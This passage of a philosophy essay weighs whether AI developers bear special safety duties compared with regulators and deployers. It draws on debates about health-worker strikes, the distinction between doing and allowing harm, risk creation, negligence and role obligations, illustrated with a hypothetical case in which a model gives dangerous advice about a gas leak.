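Sharma (2025), in the *Washington University Law Review*, makes the sort of claim about AI that Brecher rejected about health workers. The heart of the problem, she argues, is not the technology but the engineers who create it, because they either do not know how to build better systems or are told not to. Someone who wanted to defend the people who make AI could reply as follows, using the gas explosion as an example:

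1. The developer neglected a safety test, the regulator left a rule unwritten and the deployer skipped a check.
2. Any one of these precautions would have prevented the explosion, so each omission led to the same harm.
3. The strength of a duty to prevent harm depends only on the size of the harm.
4. The three parties therefore had equally strong duties, and their omissions were equally wrong.
5. Regulators and deployers have no special duty to prevent such explosions.
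6. Developers therefore have no special duty to prevent them either.

This is only one version of the objection. Brecher's remarks suggest at least three different thoughts, which people tend to run together:

- Equal omissions: omissions that have equal effects are equally wrong.
- Standing: critics who leave equally harmful things undone are in no position to blame anyone else.
- Sainthood: a duty to prevent every death would be too demanding for anyone to fulfil.

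The numbered argument assumes that developers' omissions and other people's do equal harm. If it succeeded, it would refute the share claim, because developers could not owe a larger part of a common task if everyone's duties were equally strong. The kind claim could still be true, since a duty to test a model and a duty to display an emergency number can be equally strong but different in kind. The argument would not affect the independence claim either, since two guards who both fall asleep are not excused by being equally at fault.

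### Who may complain

Disputes over strikes often raise concerns about standing. Johnstone, discussed in Essex and Weldon's review, describes how the Australian government invoked patient safety to shame striking nurses and blamed their strike for everyday failings of the health system. Huget (2020), in *Care Workers on Strike*, gives American examples. Kentucky's governor, Matt Bevin, claimed that striking teachers were putting their students at risk of sexual assault. The education secretary, Betsy DeVos, told striking teachers in Oklahoma to stay focused on what was right for children. A teacher who had spent years asking for smaller classes might reasonably question whether these officials had themselves focused on what was right for children.

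But a hypocritical official can still be right. Huget, who sides with the strikers, accepts that care workers who strike fail in their obligations to the people who depend on them. She blames the employers and officials who forced workers to choose between abandoning today's patients and accepting conditions that make good care impossible. On her account, the worker still has the obligation but is not to blame for failing to meet it.

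If a manager orders an engineer to finish a model without testing it on household emergencies, then by Huget's reasoning, most of the blame would fall on the manager and the company. The company can hardly use the same reasoning in its own defence, because it created the situation. It could try to blame its investors or competitors, but they don't usually give it orders the way it gives orders to its engineers.

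A regulator might lose its standing to blame developers by neglecting its own work. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one participant said, "I'm honestly very disappointed with the regulators, and I think most of us are." That disappointment may be justified. If the regulator never wrote a rule on gas safety, its officials will lack credibility when they criticize the developer over the explosion. But the tenant's family never had the power to write rules, so they can still complain to both. The regulator may also still be right to demand a test now, despite its past negligence.

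So even if every critic of developers were a hypocrite, their hypocrisy would have no bearing on what developers owe. Brecher's remark about his opponents' "own grounds" is slightly stronger than a charge of hypocrisy, because he is asking them to apply their principle consistently. But they can do that by admitting that they have neglected their duties too.

### The limits of duty

Brecher's comment about sainthood raises a better objection. Toynbee and colleagues, also in Essex and Weldon's review, argue that an absolute ban on doctors' strikes would require doctors to work under any conditions, at any time, with any number of patients. Nobody could live or run a hospital on those terms. Similarly, no developer could have a duty to prevent every harm its models might contribute to, because it would never finish testing them.

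McConnell and Mann (2023), in *UK doctors' strikes 2023*, think that doctors have no duty to strike to make the government fund the health system properly. They consider a strike with that main purpose supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. If a similar limit applies to AI developers, one that spent a fortune persuading a slow regulator to do its job might deserve praise, but it would have done nothing wrong by not trying.

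These limits do not excuse the developer from a moderate duty. In the worked example about competence, the developer could remove 60 units of expected harm at a cost of 5. Suppose it could also remove 20 more by spending another 200. Refusing seems defensible, because each unit of harm prevented would cost 10. But it would be odd to argue that because the second precaution is optional, the first must be too. Essex and Weldon similarly hold that health workers should give priority to patients, but that this obligation has never been absolute. In their view, a doctor may owe much more to someone in intensive care than to someone waiting for a routine check-up.

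It is also doubtful that companies can object, as people can, that a duty would require them to be saints. We hesitate to demand too much of a nurse because she has a family, needs sleep and has only one life. None of this is true of a company, though it is true of its employees and shareholders. A duty that ruined them would be hard to defend, but delaying a model's release by a month rarely requires that much sacrifice from anyone.

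### From equal harm to equal duty

The remaining argument, the numbered one, depends on two doubtful premises. One is premise 2, that the omissions led to the same harm. Suppose that a model's advice about gas would cause 100 units of expected harm in a year if nobody took precautions. The developer's test would prevent 90 per cent of this harm. The deployer's emergency message would prevent 80 per cent of whatever harm was left, whether or not the developer had tested the model.

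| Harm remaining | Deployer adds message | Deployer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 2 | 10 |
| Developer does not test | 20 | 100 |

The developer's omission makes a difference of 90 units of harm if the deployer does nothing, but only 18 if the deployer adds the message. The deployer's omission makes a difference of 80 units if the developer does nothing, but only 8 if the developer acts. If both do nothing, their omissions seem to account for a total of 170 units of harm, although only 100 occurred.

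Neiman's example of the insurance company has the same structure, since the effect of its higher rates depends on what hospitals and taxpayers do. So we can't work out how harmful an omission is by studying it in isolation. Two equally harmful omissions may become very unequal a day later because somebody else has changed a setting. If duties depended only on the harm that omissions do, those duties would change just as quickly.

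Premise 3 is more important and less plausible. If the strength of a duty depended only on the size of the harm, the burden of taking a precaution would not matter. A person who could save a stranger by making a phone call would have the same duty as one who could save him only by giving up a leg. Even consequentialists would reject this, because losing a leg is also a consequence.

Roles seem to matter too. An editorial, *Rights and Strikes in Healthcare* (2000), reports Susan Braithwaite's view that strikes by interns and residents, who are still in training, may be less blameworthy than strikes by attending physicians. A patient might suffer just as much from either strike, but she thinks the moral importance of the risk to patients depends partly on the strikers' roles.

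Brunning thinks that a person's history matters as well. Some health workers helped to create the conditions that a strike is meant to improve, for example by endorsing cuts or supporting managers who refused to listen. He suggests that they may have a stronger obligation than their colleagues to join the strike, because it would help to put right something they caused. A manager who approved the cuts would do the same damage by staying at work as a nurse who always opposed them, but the manager has more to make up for. By the same reasoning, a developer might owe more than a regulator whose omission was just as harmful, because the developer made the model that gave the bad advice.

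Some duties do not depend on harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses fiduciary duties, which people have when they use their own judgement to look after someone else's interests. Company managers, for example, owe shareholders loyalty and care because they make decisions that shareholders can't properly monitor. A fund manager who secretly puts a client's savings into his brother's business has betrayed the client even if the shares go up. The paper notes that AI assistants built for advice or companionship invite similar reliance by expressing concern for their users' interests.

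Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes an actor's liability for what it does from a duty of care for particular tasks. Suppose the developer never tests its model on gas leaks, but by luck no tenant asks about one. Nobody has been hurt, so there is nothing to compensate. But if testing was the developer's task, it has still failed to do it. Someone who looked only at harm would have no reason to criticise the developer until a tenant was hurt.

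Premise 3 is therefore false. But a more modest principle may hold, which is that if two parties could prevent the same harm with the same knowledge and the same sacrifice, and neither has made any promise or helped to cause the danger, then neither owes more than the other. This principle is hard to deny, so anyone who thinks developers have special duties has to explain why. According to Essex and Weldon, MacDougall (2013) examined three theories of why physicians might have special obligations, based on medical practice, utility and a social contract. He concluded that the theories either fail or apply only to people who have voluntarily accepted the clear codes or traditions of a self-policing profession. If he is right, special obligations are hard to justify even for physicians, whose profession has a long tradition of oaths.

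### How far competence answers the objection

The competence view can explain some of the difference between developers and others. In the earlier example, the developer's omissions and the thousand deployers' omissions were almost equally harmful, but the deployers' precautions would have cost twenty times as much. On the competence view, the developer did wrong by omitting its precautions and the deployers did not, whereas someone who considered only the harm would conclude that their duties were almost equal.

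This also helps with Loewy's refuse collectors. A city can probably train new refuse collectors in a few weeks, but training a surgeon takes at least several years. A strike by either group might be equally dangerous if nobody replaced the strikers, but refuse collectors are much easier to replace. If Gruber and Kleiner are right that replacement nurses did little for the patients who needed them most, nurses are also hard to replace, at least at short notice. Developers may be even harder to replace, because the best substitute for a missing safety test would often be another test by people with the same access to the model.

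The regulator's omission is more complicated because a rule usually prevents harm by making someone else take a precaution, so its cost includes the cost of that precaution. If a rule costs 1 to write and enforce, and the test it requires costs 5, preventing the harm costs 6. The developer could have prevented the same harm for 5 by testing without being told to. To that extent, a developer that complains about missing rules is complaining that nobody made it do something it could have done more cheaply on its own. A single rule could still be excellent value if it applied to forty developers, most of whom wouldn't otherwise test.

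Many people who point to others' omissions are arguing that those others owe more, rather than the same amount, because they have more control. The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site, quotes the Oregon Nurses Association's objection that a draft ethics code about nurses' duties during strikes was a "misplacement of responsibility", because employers must ensure safe working conditions and reduce the number of patients when they receive notice of a strike. *Protest of doctors* similarly recommends that governments take on greater responsibility for healthcare where they control the resources and make the management decisions. Applied to AI, this argument would often count against developers, which decide how much computing power and staff time to spend on safety.

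However, the competence view cannot explain why a developer would be more at fault than someone equally able to prevent the harm. Suppose that the developer and an equally capable public laboratory both neglect to test the model on gas leaks. Most of us would probably still blame the developer more, because it made the model and was selling it. If that judgment is right, something other than competence must justify it. Otherwise, the parity objection succeeds in this case.

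### Raising everyone's duties

Suppose the developer, the regulator and the deployer do have equally strong duties. Premise 5 of the numbered argument is that regulators and deployers have no special duty, and the conclusion is that developers have none either. But we could equally well start with the developer. If the developer was wrong to neglect the test, and the other omissions were just as bad, then the regulator was wrong not to write the rule and the deployer was wrong to skip the check.

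Chima (2013), in *Global medicine*, believes that everyone involved in a strike has the same duty to act for the good of society, and he uses this to ask more of each of them. He says employers should honour their wage agreements and should not fire strikers en masse. Strikers should provide a minimum level of service, and should not make wage demands that would bankrupt the employer or leave other public services short of money. Julian Bion, arguing against a strike over doctors' pensions in 2012, likewise thought that the government's responsibility for healthcare did not absolve doctors of theirs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly about AI. It gives states a positive duty to regulate AI, but would also hold designers more responsible if they go ahead despite a grave risk.

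Once omissions count, they count for everyone, including people who would rather do nothing. *The ethics of taking industrial action as a doctor*, guidance from the BMA, the British doctors' union, tells doctors considering a strike to think about the consequences of not taking action, such as the effect of current funding on the health service. A doctor who stays at work has also left something undone. A deployer that keeps using a model it has doubts about may likewise be at fault for not asking questions.

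Whether we should raise everyone's duties or lower the developer's depends on how demanding the underlying principle is. Brecher's argument works by showing that a principle has consequences its supporters would not accept. The principle that we must prevent every death we can has absurd consequences, so we should give it up. The consequences are much easier to accept if the principle is only that we must prevent serious harm when we can do so with little effort or expense. This principle implies that a regulator is at fault if it could have prevented several explosions with a page of rules and never got around to writing it, which is uncomfortable for the regulator but hardly a reason to reject the principle.

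If everyone had equal duties, the share claim would still fail, since developers would owe no more than anybody else. But it would not follow that a developer could leave its part to others. In his later essay, Glick describes a rule of Jewish law that forbids a physician to refuse a patient who comes for treatment, even if other physicians are available, because not every doctor can cure every patient. Similarly, one party's safety precaution often misses cases that another's would catch. The property company's message might appear whenever a tenant mentions gas, but not when a tenant writes that her kitchen smells of rotten eggs.

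## The view that those who create a danger must control it

A striking nurse did nothing to cause the illnesses of the patients she withholds help from, whereas the developer in the gas case trained and sold the model that generated the instruction for the tenant to relight her pilot flame. On the risk-creation view, the developer therefore has a duty to control the danger, while an equally capable stranger does not. If that is right, it explains why most of us would blame the developer more than a public laboratory that neglected the same test. The competence view could not explain this difference.

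We already think this way about other dangers. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden has to keep it locked up, even if his neighbor is a zookeeper with a better cage. She isn't responsible for confining the tiger, though she may have to help if it escapes.

A critic can ask why it should matter so much who created the danger, since the tiger is just as dangerous no matter who could have locked the gate. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by debating whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

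### Killing and letting die

In 1973, the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of patients who were about to die. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, attacks the assumption behind this policy, that killing someone is in itself worse than letting them die. He imagines two men who will each inherit a large sum if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones creeps in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, so Jones stands by, ready to push him back under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, since they have the same motive and aim. He suggests that killing seems worse to us because most of the killings we hear about are murders, while most of the cases we hear about of letting someone die involve humane doctors.

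The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Scott Hill objects that the cases differ in another way, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith could not merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm doubts that we consider Smith and Jones moral equals. She believes that if killing one of them would bring his cousin back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

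Warren Quinn's reply is more useful for thinking about developers because he separates how bad a wrong is from how much justification the act needs. The police need less justification than other people to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Similarly, Smith and Jones may be equally wicked because neither has any justification, even though killing generally needs more justification than letting die.

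On Quinn's account, the distinction may matter little when a developer skips a cheap test just to save a week. It matters more when the developer has a fairly good reason, such as needing its engineers to repair a hospital's system. This reason might justify refusing to test another company's model, but not releasing its own model untested.

In her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard tries to explain why doing harm takes more justification than allowing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, our bodies and belongings are only really ours if other people must not damage them, even when this would do somewhat more good than harm, and if we don't have to use them for others' benefit every time someone needs them. Woollard distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by whether the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. Pushing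 a boulder onto someone is part of such a sequence, but failing to stop a boulder is usually just a background condition. The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* argues that this test misses some clear cases of doing harm.

Woollard's reasoning fits the gas case well, even if her test needs repair. When we require a developer to test a model before selling it, we are asking the company to keep its own product from harming others. An outside laboratory required to test the same model would be spending time and money on a danger it did not create. We might reasonably ask for both, but the laboratory could refuse for reasons that would not excuse the developer.

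### Enabling harm

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), treat enabling harm as a third category, separate from both doing and allowing. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their view using three cases:

- Push: Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill.
- Stay Back: the cart is already rolling. Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its path, but she doesn't.
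- Remove: the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away.

Nearly everyone agrees that Sue does harm in Push and allows it in Stay Back. People disagree about Remove, and they are more likely to call it doing harm if Sue knew that Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland call it enabling, because Sue does something relevant to the injury but no complete causal process runs from her action to Bill.

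They also think we must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. They argue that this is because people who do or enable harm "give rise to cost". Bill would have been fine if nobody had been there to push the cart or remove the rock, but in Stay Back he would have been hurt even if Sue had never existed. Enablers owe less than doers because they usually have less control over whether their presence leads to harm.

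Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives an example closer to the sale of an AI model. A rich country that sells arms to a dictator contributes to harm when he uses them to terrorise his people. Barry thinks that knowingly supplying the means of harm is a particularly problematic way of contributing to it.

The theory has critics. The reviewer of *Responding to Global Poverty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that cost can explain the three categories, because we must know how people were causally involved before we can tell who gave rise to the cost. Woollard argues that some people who remove a barrier are doing harm. In one of her examples, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, whose own car is shielding him, and Bob drives the car away. She thinks Bob harms Victor because the car is Victor's. By the same reasoning, a developer may be doing harm if its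 update switches off a filter that the property company built for itself, but may not be if it stops providing a filter of its own.

### Four things a developer might do

*Training a hazardous model* is an act that creates the danger, but the tenant is safe as long as the model stays on the developer's own computers. The closest comparison may be research on deadly viruses, which *On Genies and Bottles* (Koepsell 2009) discusses. By 1977, a worldwide campaign had eradicated smallpox outside the laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples for research. There is evidence that the Soviet Union then turned the virus into a weapon, and some of the stock apparently left at least one of the two official stores.

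Koepsell uses this history to argue against the idea that scientists may investigate anything and that only the engineers and politicians who apply their discoveries are to blame for the results. He thinks the scientists who argued for keeping the samples share responsibility for a danger that need not exist. He also thinks scientists sometimes have a duty not to investigate, or at least not to publish. In another of his examples, Australian researchers put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and found that the new virus could kill vaccinated mice. They published the result, and American military researchers saw that someone might be able to do the same to smallpox.

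Koepsell offers what he calls a crude calculation for such cases. Research into something dangerous is justifiable only if the likelihood that others will discover and use it, added to the benefit of studying it now, exceeds the risk. He scores current smallpox research at 70 for likelihood, 10 for benefit and 90 for risk. The likelihood and benefit total 80, which is less than the risk, so the research should not go ahead. The scores are guesses with no common unit, and raising the benefit to 25 would reverse the result. Treating others' likely discovery as a reason to do the research also comes close to the excuse that a rival would build it anyway. But the calculation requires researchers to justify creating a danger before anyone has been hurt, and developers could be asked to do the same before training a model.

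Releasing the model is also an act, but whether it does harm or enables harm depends on what happens next. If the model, working as an agent, deletes a customer's files by itself, the case is close to Push. If the model tells a criminal how to break into a house, the case is closer to the arms sale. The gas case lies in between, because the tenant relit the flame herself but on the model's advice. Woollard thinks an unbroken sequence can include an online payment or the passing of a law, so presumably it can include a message on a tenant's phone.

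We should be cautious about this classification. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that driverless car cases differ from human cases in ways that affect how we can apply the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions we have yet to establish. Whichever label we choose, the developer, unlike a laboratory across town, contributed to the tenant's injury.

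Suppose the developer learns about the gas fault a month after release and doesn't fix it. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the company is doing something as well as failing to act, since it answers tenants' messages every day and charges for them. Quinn discusses a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train is moving on his behalf. A developer that keeps a faulty model running for the fees seems to be in much the same position.

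It's different if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can then only offer a corrected version. Failing to offer one is a genuine omission, and only what the developer did earlier explains why it is wrong.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman poisoned a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she keeps quiet, her silence is an omission, but it is hard to believe that she is merely letting him die. Nathan Hanna thinks that someone who can save either one stranger or five should normally save the five, but that the poisoner must warn her victim even if she could save five people from drowning instead. Hanna also thinks she may not drive over an unconscious man who is blocking the road, even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea. Hanna concludes that letting one's own past action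 kill someone is worse than merely allowing a death, but not as bad as killing someone now.

Developers don't intend to harm anyone, so a closer example is one where the woman mistook the poison for sugar. She seems to have nearly as strong a duty to warn the man once she discovers her mistake. Charlotte Unruh makes a similar point about carbon emissions: when we decide whether to limit the climate change that our past emissions will cause, we are deciding whether to let ourselves do harm.

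In the earlier example of the poisoned drink in the bar, a woman had to warn her neighbour because anyone in her seat would have had to. Whoever poisoned the drink has an additional reason to give the warning. Both must give it if it costs nothing, and their duties differ only when warning becomes expensive. A stranger could probably refuse to spend her savings on tracking down the man with the teapot, but the woman who filled it could not.

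| Case | Act or omission? | What the earlier act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training a hazardous model | Act | Nothing, since this act creates the danger |
| Releasing it | Act | Nothing, since this act exposes people to the danger |
| Not patching a model the developer runs | Partly an act, because the developer keeps the model running | The developer is responsible for the fault being there |
| Not patching published weights | Omission | The omission is wrong even at costs that would excuse an outsider |
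| Not warning users | Omission | The omission is wrong even at costs that would excuse an outsider |

### The parity objection again

A driver who doesn't brake and a pedestrian who doesn't shout a warning have both omitted something, and either might have prevented the collision. We still don't treat their omissions as equal, because the driver's failure to brake is part of how he drove. In the same way, the missing gas test is part of how the developer released its model. The numbered version of the parity objection leaves out this difference by treating the developer, the regulator and the deployer all as bystanders.

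Davis (2010), in *'Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces'*, holds a passer-by responsible if she could easily have saved a drowning child and didn't, but he denies that she caused the death, since the child would have drowned even if she had never come to the beach. A lifeguard who does nothing is one of the causes, because without him the beach would have had another lifeguard or been closed. The developer's omission resembles the lifeguard's, because the property company might have gone on answering the phone itself if it hadn't had the developer's model.

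Supporters of the risk-creation view can accept the modest principle that remained after the earlier discussion of parity, since it makes duties equal only among parties who have not helped to cause the danger. The developer and the public laboratory may have the same knowledge and face the same burdens, but the principle does not make their duties equal, because the developer helped to cause the danger and the laboratory did not.

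This reply doesn't distinguish developers from deployers. The property company gave its tenants the assistant, so the missing emergency message is part of the company's own course of action. The reply also does little to help Brecher's opponents. A nurse who has given a patient the wrong drug can't go on strike until someone has dealt with the consequences, but most strikers haven't created a danger like that.

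### Recklessness, negligence and due care

Creating a risk isn't always wrong. Every driver exposes other people to some danger, and we accept this if the driver takes enough care. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report that OpenAI funded, applies to developers the distinction between recklessness and negligence that Douglas applied to scientists. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who has never bothered to have them checked is negligent. Similarly, a developer that releases its model without asking it about gas leaks is negligent, and one that has seen the model give the dangerous answer and releases it anyway is reckless.

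Clatterbuck and colleagues think that developers must test AI agents extensively before release to avoid negligence, because agents are less predictable than most products. It is harder to say when taking a known risk becomes reckless. We have to weigh the size of the possible harm, the effort needed to reduce it and the chance of making up for it afterwards, and some cases will be borderline. For example, driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit is reckless, but it's less clear that driving 15 over is.

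Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a much easier case, in which a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. He compares this with OpenAI's decision whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased when he wrote. He acknowledges that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe. But he argues that far more people could die, and that OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, has not asked the people it would put at risk.

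Small risks also add up over many releases. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a two per cent chance that AI development destroys humanity. If each new model separately carried that risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent. The risks of ordinary harms add up in the same way, so a developer that releases a new version every month can't judge each one in isolation.

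The ideas of recklessness and negligence also help explain why the developer that disbanded its safety team still has a safety duty. On the competence view, it no longer had to do a study that disbanding the team had made too expensive. But a driver who can't afford to have his brakes checked has to leave the car at home. Similarly, a developer that can't afford to find out whether its model gives safe advice about gas can stop the model from answering such questions, or withdraw it. Unlike bystanders, people who create risks usually have this option.

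In 1983, Kenneth Alpern based an ethics for individual engineers on a similar idea. He argued that everyone should take due care not to contribute to significant harm, and must take more care if they could contribute to greater harm or play a more critical part in producing it. Due care includes finding out what harm one's work might do, taking precautions and being willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger.

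In the earlier worked example, each of the thousand deployers contributes to about 0.1 of the 100 units of expected harm, but the developer contributes to all 100. On Alpern's principle, the developer therefore owes much more care, even if precautions would be easy for the deployers. Davis cites Alpern as an early example of basing engineers' responsibility on their power. Alpern means the power to contribute to harm, so the principle differs from the competence view. A skilled safety researcher who has never worked on the model could prevent a great deal of harm without being in a position to cause any.

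An engineer might object that managers decide what to sell. Alpern replied that a dangerous product also needs engineers to design it and submit the design, so the harm could not happen if they refused. He recognised that engineers could suffer for refusing, and wanted government regulation, legal remedies and professional organisations to support those who refused, with strikes if necessary. The objection is weaker when a company makes it, because the company controls both the design and the decision to sell.

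### Users and their choices

A developer may object that its model harmed nobody until someone decided to use it. Courts have their own rules about when a later choice relieves an earlier party of liability, but morally it matters what the user knew. The tenant chose to relight the flame because she trusted advice she couldn't check, so her choice is part of the harm the developer should have foreseen. A burglar who asks a model how to pick a lock knows what he is doing and bears most of the blame. But his choice doesn't by itself clear the developer, just as a dictator's choice to use his weapons doesn't clear the dealer who sold them. The developer's responsibility for the burglary depends on whether it could have expected such requests and how much its model added to what burglars already knew.

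A developer's responsibility also depends on how much control it left to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss two crashes from 2016. If Tesla had told a driver to supervise his car in autonomous mode, it could make sense to hold him accountable when the car hit a truck. But if a passenger in Google's self-driving car could not supervise it, Google was at least partly responsible when the car hit a bus, and the company accepted this.

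Even a human supervisor may know less than she needs to. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and early reports blamed the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for watching a video on her phone. Vasquez says that she was only listening to it, and was looking at a work phone that the company had told her to monitor. She also believed that the car's automatic braking system was working, but Uber had disabled it. Whatever Vasquez did wrong, Uber had removed a safeguard meant to stop the car.

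### Other people who help to create the risk

One objection to this view is that developers are only one of many parties that create the risk. Chip makers supply the hardware to train a model, investors fund the work and customers make it profitable. Without any one of these groups there might be no model, so if creating a risk brings a duty to control it, they seem to have that duty too.

This is largely true, but it does not reduce what developers owe. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste in a river and poison a woman downstream. The waste of any five would have killed her, so her death did not depend on any one polluter, but he thinks each is responsible and must compensate for the harm. Davis also rejects the argument that nobody is responsible when many people contributed to a result.

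The contributors still don't all have equally demanding duties. Barry and Øverland hold that people must bear more when they have more control over whether they give rise to cost, and Alpern holds that people must take more care when they play a more critical part. A chip maker can refuse to supply a careless developer, but it doesn't choose the training data or set the release date. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated developers as primarily responsible because they decide on a model's design and critical settings. An investor who presses the company to release before the tests are finished bears more responsibility than one who owns shares through a pension fund.

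### Releases that do more good than harm

Unlike the tiger in the garden, which doesn't benefit the neighbours, most AI models are useful. Someone who releases a model that prevents ten accidents for each one it causes has arguably made people safer, and it seems harsh to say they have created a danger.

Benefits can justify releasing a model without justifying carelessness. Suppose an untested model would do 240 units of net good a year, and a test would use resources worth 5 units and prevent 60 units of harm in the first year. If testing delays the release by a month, people lose 20 units of benefit. The total loss is 25 units, so the developer should still test. If testing takes three months, the total loss is 65 units, and the test is worthwhile only if it keeps preventing harm in later years. In that case, the developer might release the model now but stop it from giving advice about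 gas.

This calculation leaves out who gets the benefits. A tenant who dies in an explosion gains nothing from other people's time savings. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, describes a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in her car don't work. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was having the belts repaired. Clatterbuck and colleagues question this difference, since people can also complain if excessive caution deprives them of something good. A patient who needed the delayed model could make that complaint.

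Häggström accepts that nobody could carry out a large engineering project if each person had a veto, so he argues for democratic consent instead. He also thinks developers have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Douglas, whose work on scientists' duty of care supported the competence view, told The Irish Times in 2024 that it was up to the scientists promoting generative AI to show that it was beneficial. Her minimum standard for all scientists is "don't make the world worse". The public laboratory doesn't have to show any of this, because it isn't exposing anyone to a risk.

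### If only results matter

A consequentialist will reject the argument's premise that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Without that premise, having created the danger gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the explosion. Jonathan Bennett reached a similar conclusion by analysing the distinction between doing and allowing. On his account, roughly, someone does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have. The number of alternatives seems morally unimportant. Bennett thought doing harm seems worse to us because it is usually easier to avoid.

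A consequentialist who thinks that letting people die is as bad as killing them would still hold developers responsible. She will judge a developer's silence about a known fault as harshly as its release of the model. She may also want a rule that makes companies control the dangers they create, because they will then create fewer. But she would support that rule only for its effects, so if the public laboratory could control a danger better at the same cost, she would give it the job.

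An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another reason for doubt. They asked people to choose between plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent of respondents preferred it to a gamble. When they said that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22 per cent chose it. We can also describe the gas case in two ways, by saying that the developer failed to make its model safe or that it put a dangerous model on the market. If our judgement of the case depends on which description we use, we shouldn't rely on it.

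Kamm answers that we can usually tell which description is right by asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. If the developer had done nothing, there would have been no assistant to give the tenant bad advice. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported a second finding that is harder to dismiss, which is that people's moral judgements affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing. So when we say that a developer did harm, we may partly be expressing a view we already held about its guilt. If so, we can't use the classification to support that view.

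### Which claims the view supports

The risk-creation view most strongly supports the kind claim. A developer that has released a faulty model has to repair it, warn its users or withdraw it, even when the burden would excuse an outsider. The public laboratory would not have this duty even if it had the same model, equipment and staff, so the duty passes the strict test for being special. It does grow out of everyone's general duty not to expose other people to unreasonable risks. Others can also acquire it. If the property company introduces a new fault by retraining the model on its own repair records, it has to control that fault, just as the developer has to control the original one.

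The share claim has good but less definite support. Developers usually contribute to more of the expected harm than any one deployer, and they make more of the decisions that determine its size. But a deployer that gives a harmless model control of a gas valve may itself have created most of the danger.

The view also supports part of the independence claim. Other people's negligence doesn't release the developer from its duty, just as one polluter isn't excused because nine others also pollute. It's less clear how much of the duty remains when someone else fixes the problem. If the regulator's engineers have already removed the gas fault from every copy of the model, the developer has nothing left to repair, though it may owe them the cost of the work.

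## The view that developers are bound by what they have taken on

On the undertaking view, a developer has safety duties because it has accepted a role or made a commitment that others rely on. Suppose the developer had promised the property company that it would test the model on household emergencies every month. If the regulator's engineers removed the gas fault from every copy of the model, the developer would have no danger left to control, but it would still have to run next month's test unless the property company released it from the promise. Glick drew on the same idea when he told Brecher that health workers had voluntarily committed themselves to the people they serve.

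The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes gives an example of how much a role can change what a person ought to do. Most of us would see nothing wrong with a woman sitting in a corner with a newspaper and a cup of coffee, since she hasn't hurt anyone or stolen anything. But if she is a nurse at work in a crowded emergency room, she ought to put down the paper and see to the patients.

Suppose another nurse, just as skilled, is in the same room because her son has sprained his ankle. Both women could help the same patients with the same effort, and neither made anyone ill. We would expect the visitor to step in if someone collapsed in front of her, but only the nurse on duty owes the patients an evening's work. Neither competence nor risk creation can explain this difference. The difference is also compatible with the modest principle we kept from the discussion of parity, which made duties equal only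 among people who had made no promise.

### How a role can bind someone

In 1994, the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The function of the role determines what the requirement is, and the role itself gives it force. For example, a bus driver's function is to carry passengers, which involves watching the road, and she is obligated to watch it because she is the driver.

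Hardimon criticised what he called the standard view, that we acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, and that obligations from roles we never chose are doubtful if they exist at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even an unchosen role, such as being somebody's sister, can bind us if it is "reflectively acceptable" (roughly, if we would judge, after stepping back from the role, that people ought to occupy it).

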